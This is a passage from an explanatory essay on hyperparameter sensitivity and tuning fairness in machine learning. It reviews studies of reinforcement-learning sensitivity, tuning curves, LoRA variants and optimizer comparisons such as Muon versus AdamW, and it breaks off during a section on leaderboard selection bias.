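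In *Which Hyperparameters Matter?*, Aung, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three small networks. For an image classifier, they varied eight hyperparameters with two or three values each, which gives 384 combinations of values and 255 groups of hyperparameters. They ran each configuration only once, so differences between random seeds add to the variance. They also tried only two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the Shapley effect for learning rate does not cover higher rates, where failures are more likely.

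### One setting for every task

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions in an environment and learns from the rewards. People often tune an algorithm separately for each environment, and Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of its performance depends on doing so. Since raw rewards differ enormously between environments, they rescaled the scores in each one so that the 5th percentile of all results became 0 and the 95th became 1. Writing Γ(*e*, *h*) for the rescaled score of setting *h* in environment *e*, the sensitivity is

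mean over *e* of [max over *h* of Γ(*e*, *h*)] − max over *h* of [mean over *e* of Γ(*e*, *h*)]

Hyperparameter sensitivity can be measured as the average score when each environment gets its own best setting, minus the average score of the best single setting for all of them. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 in two environments, another scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a third scores 0.8 in both. Separate tuning gives an average of 1.0 and the best shared setting gives 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

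This property differs from learning-rate sensitivity. An algorithm that works at only one precise setting would have zero sensitivity by this measure if that setting were the same in every environment.

Adkins and colleagues used the measure to test the common belief that normalization makes reinforcement learning easier to tune. Normalization here means rescaling the observations, or quantities that the algorithm estimates from the rewards, not the normalization layers inside a transformer. The belief is plausible because rescaling should let one learning rate suit environments with large and small rewards. They trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, and six variants with some form of normalization on five simulated robots. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which gave 625 settings, and ran each algorithm 200 times per setting on each robot, for a total of more than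 4.3 million runs.

None of the PPO variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. PPO relies on "advantages", estimates of how much better an action was than expected. Three variants rescaled these estimates. All three raised both performance and sensitivity, and two raised sensitivity more than performance. Rescaling the observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

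The pattern held when the researchers left out any one of the five robots. However, all five are fairly similar, and a set of environments with more varied reward sizes might favor normalization more. The researchers also discarded settings at which an algorithm diverged in over 10% of runs, so their figures mostly exclude outright failure, which accounts for most learning-rate sensitivity.

A companion measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters one must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some variants gained nearly all the benefit from tuning three of the four hyperparameters, while the performance of others rose almost linearly up to the fourth.

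### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows the best score found so far against the number of configurations tried. It is easiest to analyze for random search, in which every trial draws its settings independently from the same ranges. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that one random trial scores *y* or less. The best of *k* trials is at most *y* only if all *k* are, so its distribution is

*F*(*y*)<sup>*k*</sup>

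For losses, where lower is better, the corresponding formula is 1 − (1 − *F*(*y*))<sup>*k*</sup>. The median result of a ten-trial search is at about the 93rd percentile of single trials, because 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5.

If 5% of the search space is good, 60 trials have about a 95% chance of finding a good setting, because the chance that they all miss is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%. This chance depends on the share of the space that is good, which depends on the ranges, and not directly on the number of hyperparameters. Doubling the width of one range by adding only useless values reduces the share to 2.5% and the chance of success with 60 trials to 78%.

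Tuning curves make comparisons fairer by showing which method is better at each budget, but researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed how these estimates can mislead by comparing two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text one item at a time). They drew two samples of 25 trials from the same data. The LSTM eventually overtook the simple network in one sample but never did in the other, and the estimated curves gave no indication that the samples would disagree.

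They solve this by putting a confidence band around the whole curve. They first calculate a band for *F* without assuming a particular shape for the distribution, then raise its upper and lower limits to the power *k*. With 48 trials each, the 80% bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa did not overlap, which is strong evidence that the newer model is better at every budget they looked at.

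The same curves can show whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. The "tuning risk" is the difference in performance between tuning every hyperparameter and leaving one at its default. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and colleagues compared searching from one to four training epochs with using the default of three. After accounting for computing time, they found weak evidence that the default was better. A hyperparameter can therefore affect the score without being worth tuning on a small budget.

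### A simple surface near the best settings

Plotting the loss against all the hyperparameters gives a surface whose lowest point is at the best settings. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* that this surface is close to a quadratic bowl over a surprisingly large region, with some noise from the random seeds.

The bowl shape predicts how random search will progress:

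1. Near the best loss *y*\*, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best settings.
2. The settings with a loss below *y* therefore form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √(*y* − *y*\*).
3. In *d* dimensions, the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to (*y* − *y*\*)<sup>*d*/2</sup>.
4. Random trials spread evenly over the space land in the ellipsoid with a probability proportional to its volume.

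Directions in which the loss is flat do not count toward *d*, so *d* is the effective number of hyperparameters. Researchers can estimate it by fitting the formula, with a noise term, to the scores of a random search.

The group ran 1,024 random configurations for each of three networks: a language model with 33 million parameters, DeBERTaV3, and the image classifier ResNet18. The formula fitted the best 44% of trials for the language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. The group also took eight ResNet18 configurations, from poor to excellent, and retrained each one 128 times. The scores followed a bell curve except at the worst configurations, and at the better ones the standard deviation settled at 0.12 percentage points, close to the 0.10 points that Wightman and colleagues found across 100 seeds of ResNet-50.

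Researchers varied seven hyperparameters over the same ranges in AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext Tiny, three image classifiers from different periods, and the effective number of hyperparameters was 2 for all three. For DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with five hyperparameters, it was 1. With an effective number of 2, halving the remaining gap to the best loss takes about twice as many trials. If the effective number were 7, it would take about 11 times as many.

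With an effective number of 2, the two directions that matter can be combinations of hyperparameters, such as the product of learning rate and weight decay, so we can't use the number to pick which two hyperparameters to tune. The number also applies only to the better part of the search space, and the researchers chose by eye where that part begins. The finding is compatible with the fractal borders that Sohl-Dickstein mapped, because those borders separate runs that converge from runs that fail, while the bowl describes average scores among the better settings.

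### A study of 162,864 policies

The largest of these studies, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), tested both how much hyperparameters matter and which ones matter. The researchers trained 162,864 policies on recorded data, without letting them practice in the environment, using nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time. They compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets involve continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and the other half are Atari video games. They ran only five of the algorithms on the Atari datasets. They ran 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. A score of 0 means a policy performed as well as random actions, and 1 means it performed as well as whatever produced the recorded data.

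For each hyperparameter they calculated Spearman's rank correlation *ρ* with the score. It is 1 if the score always rises with the hyperparameter, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. They then divided the size of each correlation by the sum for all the algorithm's hyperparameters:

*s<sub>h</sub>* = |*ρ<sub>h</sub>*| / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*ρ<sub>j</sub>*|

In continuous control, the three leading hyperparameters held 54% to 78% of the total, according to the summary figures, and even more for two algorithms that the group discusses individually (85.8% and 88.7%). They conclude that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters. On Atari the learning rate led for every algorithm. In continuous control the leader varied:

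| Algorithm | Leading hyperparameter in continuous control |
|---|---|
| ACT, VQ-BeT | learning rate |
| BCQ | discount factor (how much future rewards count) |
| Decision Transformer | number of hidden units |
| ReBRAC | strength of the penalty on the policy |
| CQL | threshold in the "conservative" part of the loss |
| Diffusion Policy | number of diffusion steps |

These hyperparameters matter most overall, but not on every dataset. ACT predicts short sequences of actions, and on several datasets its most important hyperparameter was how many of those actions it carries out before predicting again. For VQ-BeT, one of the lesser loss weights mattered most on human demonstrations of hammering, and another mattered most on human demonstrations of turning a pen. Tuning only the learning rate may therefore miss the hyperparameter that matters most for a given task.

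The shares need careful interpretation because a rank correlation measures how consistently performance rises or falls as a hyperparameter increases. A hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of its range can therefore have a correlation near zero, even if performance is very poor at both ends. Rank correlation also treats each hyperparameter separately, so it misses interactions, as do the variance shares of single hyperparameters.

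The shares add up to 100% no matter how weak the correlations are. On Atari, the learning rate had a 56% share for CQL, with a typical correlation of 0.655. It had a 39% share for BCQ, where the correlation was only 0.234 and even the better settings scored little above random play.

If none of VQ-BeT's 12 hyperparameters had any effect, the three largest correlations would still make up about half of the total by chance. Omi and colleagues instead compare their figures with an even split, in which the top three would hold 25%. VQ-BeT's 74.5% is well above the chance level. ACT has only six hyperparameters, and its top three would hold roughly three quarters by chance, so its 88.7% is less impressive than it seems. The evidence for concentration is real but weaker than the comparison with an even split suggests.

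Tuning also changed which algorithm looked best. The researchers compared their tuned versions of several algorithms with the originals on 49 datasets, running the originals with the settings their developers recommend, or the closest available. After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ on both of the study's summary measures. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often comes near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but here it ranked near the middle in continuous control. A version of behavior cloning that first filters out poorer recordings ranked first on Atari.

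Scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, and in 83% after outlying settings were removed. Running one configuration with more seeds therefore does not reduce the larger source of uncertainty. Among the best quarter of settings, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

In continuous control, most of the gain came within 25 to 50 trials, which Omi and colleagues recommend as a practical budget, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle than the scores. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

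Algorithm rankings can also depend on the choice of datasets, even after thorough tuning. In random sets of ten continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summary measures 24.7% of the time. With 20 datasets, this fell to 15.5%.

Few people can run 50 trials per task, so the researchers also looked for better default settings. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from each environment, then took the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common choice for the rest. They tested these defaults with six algorithms on 25 environments that were not used to choose them. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters, was 0.47 with a popular software library's existing defaults, 0.70 with the new ones, and 0.93 with full tuning.

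The new defaults thus provide about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. This suggests that good settings often overlap between environments even though the most important hyperparameter changes. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of full tuning in real use, because the researchers scored every policy by running it in a simulator. People often learn from recorded data because trying out policies is expensive or unsafe.

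### Are transformers more sensitive than LSTMs?

Researchers often describe transformers as unusually sensitive to their hyperparameters. This reputation comes partly from *Applying the Transformer to Character-level Transduction* (2020), which reports that a transformer beat an older recurrent network at producing word forms only with a batch size of at least 128. *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Wiemerslage, Gorman and von der Wense, 2024) tests whether transformers are unusually sensitive, using defined measures of sensitivity.

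They compared transformers with LSTMs on two tasks: inflection, which turns "be" into "am" for the first person singular, and converting spelling into pronunciation. For each architecture, task and language they ran 200 random configurations and ranked them by accuracy. These are the averages over languages:

| | LSTM, inflection | Transformer, inflection | LSTM, pronunciation | Transformer, pronunciation |
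|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100th-best run, relative to the best | 98.3% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| 150th-best run, relative to the best | 96.8% | 74.5% | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| Runs within one point of the best | 44.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% | 34.7% |

The better half of the runs looks much the same for both architectures, but in the poorer half, transformers fail more badly. Someone who trains once with guessed settings might notice this difference, but it would hardly be noticeable to someone who can run a few dozen trials.

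Wiemerslage and colleagues also measured whether similar configurations get similar scores. They ranked each hyperparameter's values and sorted the configurations by their average rank. On the inflection task, accuracy differed between neighboring configurations by an average of 31.6 points for transformers and 15.9 for LSTMs. The method is crude, because a high learning rate with a small batch can have the same average rank as a low learning rate with a large one. When they sorted by batch size alone, the average difference for transformers was 30.2 points, so they found no special sensitivity to batch size. With equal tuning, the transformers were no more accurate than the LSTMs, contrary to the 2020 result.

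*Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024), a study of machine fault detection, also found that the transformer was more sensitive, but that tuning improved it more. On one dataset, the transformer's accuracy ranged from 8% to 100% with a median of 69%, and the default settings reached 93%. On another, its best accuracy was 40% higher than the best LSTM's. The spread between best and worst accuracy is the simplest measure of sensitivity, but a single terrible configuration can make it large.

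### The choice of range and scale

All these measures depend on which values the researchers tried. Wiemerslage and colleagues gave the transformers two to eight layers on each side of the network, but the LSTMs only one or two on the input side and always one on the output side. This follows common practice, but it meant the LSTMs had fewer configurations that could perform poorly, which could explain part of the difference. Omi and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.01 for most algorithms but only up to 0.001 for Diffusion Policy, one of the algorithms for which the learning rate was not the most important hyperparameter.

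The scale on which we sample a hyperparameter matters as much as the range. If we draw learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.01, about 90% of them will be above 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, only a third will be. Even with the same network and limits, this changes the distribution of scores, and so the tuning curve, the variance shares and the rank correlations. In 2025 Lourie and colleagues recommended starting with a logarithmic scale for hyperparameters that must be positive, and using the narrowest limits that still contain the best settings.

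Omi and colleagues checked whether their search ranges were too narrow or too wide. If the ranges had been too narrow, the best configurations would have had values near the ends more often than the rest, but both groups had at least one value within 5% of the end of its range about equally often. To test whether the ranges were too wide, the group removed the 10% and then the 25% of runs nearest the ends, and each algorithm's most important hyperparameter stayed the same. Adkins and colleagues note that their own sensitivity measure also depends on the spacing of the values, the rescaling of the scores and the choice of environments, and that adding a few easy environments could make an algorithm seem less sensitive than it is. Sensitivity figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both searched the same ranges, on the same scales, for similar tasks.

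## How much of a reported improvement comes from better tuning?

Better tuning sometimes accounts for all of a reported improvement. Suppose two training methods each reach 80% accuracy at their best learning rate, which is 0.001 for method A and 0.0001 for method B, and each loses 5 points when the rate is ten times too high or too low. B would then beat A by 80% to 75% in a comparison at 0.0001, and A would beat B by the same margin at 0.001. Running more seeds would make either result look more certain, even though the two methods are equally good when each is tuned.

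Published comparisons can easily favor the new method. Its inventors try it many times while developing it, so by publication they have found settings that suit it. The baseline, the older method they compare it with, may still use settings from an earlier paper. Wightman and colleagues found that the ranking of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S reversed when the training recipe changed, and Omi and colleagues found that the control algorithm IQL overtook BCQ after tuning.

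### An early case: LSTM language models

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned three kinds of recurrent network with an automatic search. The LSTM dates from 1997. The other two were recent and had beaten it in print: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), and NAS, whose design came from an automated search over architectures. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. These are test results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters:

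| Network | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest network, went from last place to first. Retraining with other seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a difference of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's lead over the RHN is therefore clearly real, and its lead over NAS is probably real. Melis and colleagues suspect that the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. On a third dataset, where the networks predicted characters, the larger LSTM and RHN tied.

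They also measured how much worse a model performs with settings tuned on a different dataset. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than most of the differences between architectures that researchers were reporting at the time. But tuning took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for a single four-layer LSTM.

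### Ten ways to fine-tune a language model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained language model to a new task while leaving its original weights fixed. It adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to each chosen weight matrix and trains only *A* and *B*. The rank is the inner dimension that *A* and *B* share.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, reporting gains of 10% to 40% over LoRA or over each other. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how researchers had tuned these variants. They collected 54 papers from three years of major conferences and journals, plus ten prominent or recent preprints. Of these 64 papers, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank.

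The group then tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants. Five start *A* and *B* from different values, three change the form of the added term, and one changes the optimizer. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the tasks covered mathematics, commonsense reasoning, code and instruction following. The researchers tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over ranges wide enough to include each method's best.

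PiSSA is a good example. It starts *BA* from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, whereas ordinary LoRA starts it at zero. With Gemma-3-1B, a rank of 128 and a batch size of 64, their accuracies on mathematics were:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% |
| 0.00006 | 13.23% | 18.11% |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% |
| 0.0006 | 20.46% | 19.11% |
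| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 9.57% |

At the lowest of these learning rates, PiSSA's score is one and a half times LoRA's, but at 0.0011 it is more than four points lower than LoRA's. Their best scores are 20.68% and 20.46%, each with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points over three runs, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

The other results were similar. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods' best mathematics scores fell within 0.84 points of each other, though PiSSA needed a learning rate ten times lower than LoRA's. For the larger models, Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with only four variants. The best scores of these five methods fell within 0.43 points of each other in mathematics and 1.75 in code on Llama-2-7B, and within 1.81 in mathematics on Llama-2-13B. The results also differed slightly by rank, with PiSSA trailing LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low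 ranks and leading by 0.33 at the highest.

Lee and colleagues attribute the large differences in best learning rate to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. They measured it layer by layer at the start of fine-tuning, for the variants that change the starting values. In Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA began with about ten times LoRA's sharpness, which agrees well with its best learning rate being ten times lower. Two variants that began with about twice LoRA's sharpness had best rates 1.8 and 3.2 times lower than LoRA's.

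The match between sharpness and best learning rate is looser at the extreme, where a sharpness up to 100 times LoRA's went with a best rate only 18 times lower. That isn't surprising, since Cohen and colleagues showed that sharpness changes during training. The Llama-2-7B results are harder to explain. If only starting sharpness mattered, PiSSA should have failed first, but at a learning rate of 0.0011 it still scored 27.83% in mathematics and 26.90% in code, while every other method collapsed on at least one of the two.

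The study provides strong evidence that most of the published ranking came from the choice of learning rate, but it doesn't rule out that some variants are better. The researchers kept the schedule and warmup fixed, and they judged methods only by accuracy on the new task, although some variants are designed to preserve more of what the model already knew. They also note that LoRA-One, which they did not test, showed a gain of about 2% in a study that searched learning rates thoroughly.

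### Faster optimizers for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training a language model, so even a modest speedup saves a lot of money. Most developers have used AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately. Newer methods treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon, the best known, takes the running average of the gradients for a matrix, writes it as *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup> (its singular value decomposition), and uses approximately *UV*<sup>T</sup> as the update. This makes all the update's singular values about equal, so a few strong directions no longer dominate it.

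Papers on new optimizers have typically claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a study first released in 2025, tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the speedup as

*D*<sub>AdamW</sub> / *D*<sub>new</sub>

where *D*<sub>new</sub> is the number of tokens the new optimizer trained on and *D*<sub>AdamW</sub> is the number AdamW would need to reach the same loss, according to a curve fitted to its results.

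Many earlier papers on new optimizers used AdamW as the baseline and took its settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the new optimizers had claimed. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also be unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

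The researchers tuned the hyperparameters in three stages. On models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. In larger or longer runs, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the settings from a fitted formula.

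After all this, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The methods that treat matrices as a whole were the fastest, at about 1.3 times AdamW's speed for the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up on benchmarks. With the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten tasks and Muon averaged 66.98%.

Rankings also changed during training. Loss curves crossed, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell, so the optimizer ahead halfway through might not be ahead at the end. Rankings depended on the amount of training data too. Muon led at about 20 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times that amount.

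Small errors in tuning have such large effects here because the loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computation, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in computation (0.02/0.05). A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore create or wipe out a 1.4× speedup.

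### Does Muon's advantage last?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the advantage doesn't have to shrink as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then adjusted the settings for larger models by rules based on model size. Muon, Soap and a related method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. It also fell below 1.1 times for the largest model when they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW. Doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay that their own rules gave for the larger models did not improve the results.

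Weight decay may explain much of the disagreement. Wen's group had concluded from smaller models that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, while Qiu's group found that its weight decay had to change as well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a follow-up by some of Wen's group, replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. Ordinary Muon again gained about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but the new version gained 20% to 30%. An 8-billion-parameter run also beat AdamW, by 0.04 in loss, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

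The largest comparison, NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token, on one to three trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but benchmark results were mixed. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal batch sizes, Muon led by 2.9 points in mathematics and tied in coding. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it led by 4.5 points in coding and trailed by 3.3 in mathematics, but in that comparison Muon used twice AdamW's batch size and increased it gradually at the start.

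Khona and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that both optimizers could use the same learning rate, instead of tuning each one separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this the wrong way to adjust Muon for wider networks. If they're right, the comparison may understate Muon's advantage. But nobody showed that the shared rate was the best one for AdamW. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated that Muon would fall behind AdamW at around 7 billion parameters, and the runs show no sign of this. They are good evidence that Muon works at this scale, but we can't tell from them whether its true advantage is 1.1 or 1.4.

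Even with good tuning, which optimizer wins can depend on whether they are compared at equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models, using 23 configurations for each optimizer on each task. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs that used equal data. With equal training time, AdamW's average loss over the run was 3% to 7% lower on the language models, because Muon's update step took over half of the training time. The study used a basic implementation on one processor, and according to Wen and colleagues, good implementations reduce the overhead to under 10%.

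*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that Muon's advantage over AdamW in pretraining loss survives hyperparameter tuning but may not carry over to the model people eventually use. The researchers pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters, then fine-tuned them and measured both how well they learned the new task and how much they forgot, as shown by the rise in their loss on the original kind of text. Muon always had the lower loss after pretraining, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned more during fine-tuning for a given amount of forgetting. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and only 10 for the largest. AdamW still overtook Muon when the researchers chose the pretraining settings for the best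 result after fine-tuning.

### One dispute, two search spaces

Even when every method is tuned, searching the wrong ranges can lead to the wrong conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by testing a well-known claim that SGD produces better image classifiers than Adam. They trained the VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When they tuned only the learning rate, SGD won, as in the original study. When they also tuned Adam's *ε*, a small constant in the denominator of its update rule, the two performed about equally. The confidence intervals supported both conclusions, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

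To reason about this, they imagine a demon who wants to mislead us. It may run any searches it likes, with any ranges and seeds, and delete the results it dislikes, as long as its expected computing time is at most *t*. For a claim *p*, such as "SGD beats Adam", a way of drawing conclusions is safe if

not (◇<sub>*t*</sub>*Bp* and ◇<sub>*t*</sub>*B*¬*p*)

Here *Bp* means we conclude *p*, ¬*p* is the opposite of *p*, and ◇<sub>*t*</sub> means the demon can reliably bring something about within its budget. In words, the demon must not be able to get us to conclude both a claim and its opposite. The demon represents honest researchers who happen to pick different ranges.

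Their defense changes how we read the results of a random search:

1. Run *K* × *R* random trials.
2. Split them into *R* groups of *K*.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group separately.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all *R* groups agree, and otherwise conclude nothing.

They prove that this is safe if *R* is at least √(*t e*<sup>*γK*</sup>/*K*). The constant *γ* limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ, so that no region of settings is more than *e*<sup>*γ*</sup> times as likely under one as under another. Because of the square root, guarding against a demon with 100 times the budget takes only ten times as many groups.

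But the condition on *γ* is very strict. Suppose *K* is 10 and the demon has time for 1,000 trials. If *γ* is 0.1, so that probabilities can differ by about 10%, we need 17 groups, or 170 trials. If *γ* is 0.5, we need 122 groups, or 1,220 trials, which is more than the demon has time for. And if one search includes values that another leaves out, no finite *γ* satisfies the condition. This happened in the original dispute, where one side had kept *ε* fixed. The theorem covers small differences in how people sample a range, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about which range to search.

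Cooper and colleagues used a looser version in their experiment, with 200 runs per optimizer. They repeatedly drew 11 results and took a majority vote, and 78.8% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. That was enough to reject the claim if they required a 75% majority, but if they required 80% they could conclude nothing.

The experiment searched values of Adam's *ε* from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, whereas the default is 10<sup>−8</sup>. Adam's step is proportional to *m*/(√*v* + *ε*), where *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square. With *ε* that large, √*v* hardly matters, and the step is close to *m*/*ε*, which is SGD with momentum under a rescaled learning rate. This is why Adam did as well as SGD in this experiment.

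Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, studied the same dispute by mapping which optimizer won across a range of settings. They found that the learning rate accounted for almost all of the variation and *ε* for almost none. But their values of *ε* stopped at 10<sup>−4</sup>, a factor of 10<sup>14</sup> below the range in Cooper's final experiment, so the two results are compatible. Their map also compares SGD and Adam at the same learning rate at every point, so it shows how easily a shared rate can decide the winner, but much less about which optimizer is better when each has its own rate.

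### Equal budgets or equal success?

Methods being compared are usually expected to have equal tuning budgets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, from the learning rate to numerical precision, and recommends comparable budgets across optimizers. It also warns against biasing the comparison the other way by forcing a new method to use AdamW's settings.

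Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal chances, however. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse the result would be, relative to the best of all 23 configurations, if someone could try only a few of them at random:

| Configurations tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon seems harder to tune, but the researchers point out that the figures depend on which configurations were in each set. People have used Adam for over a decade and know roughly which settings work well. A narrow range based on that experience contains more good candidates, and the tuning budget doesn't include the earlier tuning.

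The alternative is equal success, which means tuning each method until more searching stops helping and then comparing the best results. Wen and colleagues came close to this for the smaller models. This approach removes the advantage of prior experience, but it takes far more compute, and nobody can be sure that a search is complete, especially if it changes one setting at a time. It also favors methods with more hyperparameters. If adjusting *ε* can turn Adam into SGD, then Adam with unlimited tuning can hardly do worse than SGD, and we learn little from the comparison about Adam as people use it.

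I think the fair standard depends on the question. A researcher who claims that a new idea raises the best achievable performance should have to show it when the new method and the baseline have been tuned with equal success. Someone who can do only ten runs needs to know which method is likely to be better after ten runs, so that comparison should give each method an equal budget and the ranges a typical user would choose. The tuning curves of Lourie and colleagues can serve both purposes because they compare methods at every budget up to the largest one tested.

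A method can also be valuable without improving peak performance. If it works well with its default settings, it removes the need for a hyperparameter search, which may be infeasible for a very large model. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, has a track that tests this. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the track as requiring an algorithm to succeed on nine different workloads with one fixed set of hyperparameters.

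Such a claim needs its own evidence, because a win at one learning rate doesn't show whether a method is robust or merely suits that rate. Melis and colleagues wanted researchers to report when a model performs well only in a narrow range of settings. Lee and colleagues' Gemma-3-1B results allow a rough check of this for PiSSA. With a batch size of 64, PiSSA reached at least 18.5% accuracy, about 90% of the best score, at four of the 12 learning rates, while LoRA did so at three. PiSSA's range was also one learning rate wider with batch sizes of 16 and 128. This is a small advantage for someone who has to guess the learning rate, but a larger one than the two methods' nearly equal best scores suggest.

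## Why can a leaderboard hide tuning and selection?

A leaderboard shows a single score for a model, which may be the best of many that the developer saw. The entry usually leaves out the tuning budget, how many runs failed, how many finished variants the developer compared, and how much the score would change with a different seed. It often leaves out the prompt format and the scoring method too.

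Suppose two companies have equally good training methods. One trains a single model and submits it, while the other trains ten and submits the one with the highest score. The second company will usually rank higher, and its entry will look the same as one from a company with a better method.

### The best of *k* variants

We can calculate how much this kind of selection inflates a score. Let *k* variants be equally good, with a true score of *μ*, and let each measured score differ from *μ* by independent normal noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one variant scores *x* or less, the best of *k* scores *x* or less with probability *F*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, the same formula that gives tuning curves. The expected gap between the best score and a typical one is then

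∫ [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>] d*x*

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the gap is always positive. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, use this argument to prove that the best of two or more scores is biased upward whenever the scores vary at all. For normal noise the gap is *σm<sub>k</sub>*, where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. With noise of 0.5 points it comes to:

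| Variants tried | *m<sub>k</sub>* | Inflation, independent noise | Inflation, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
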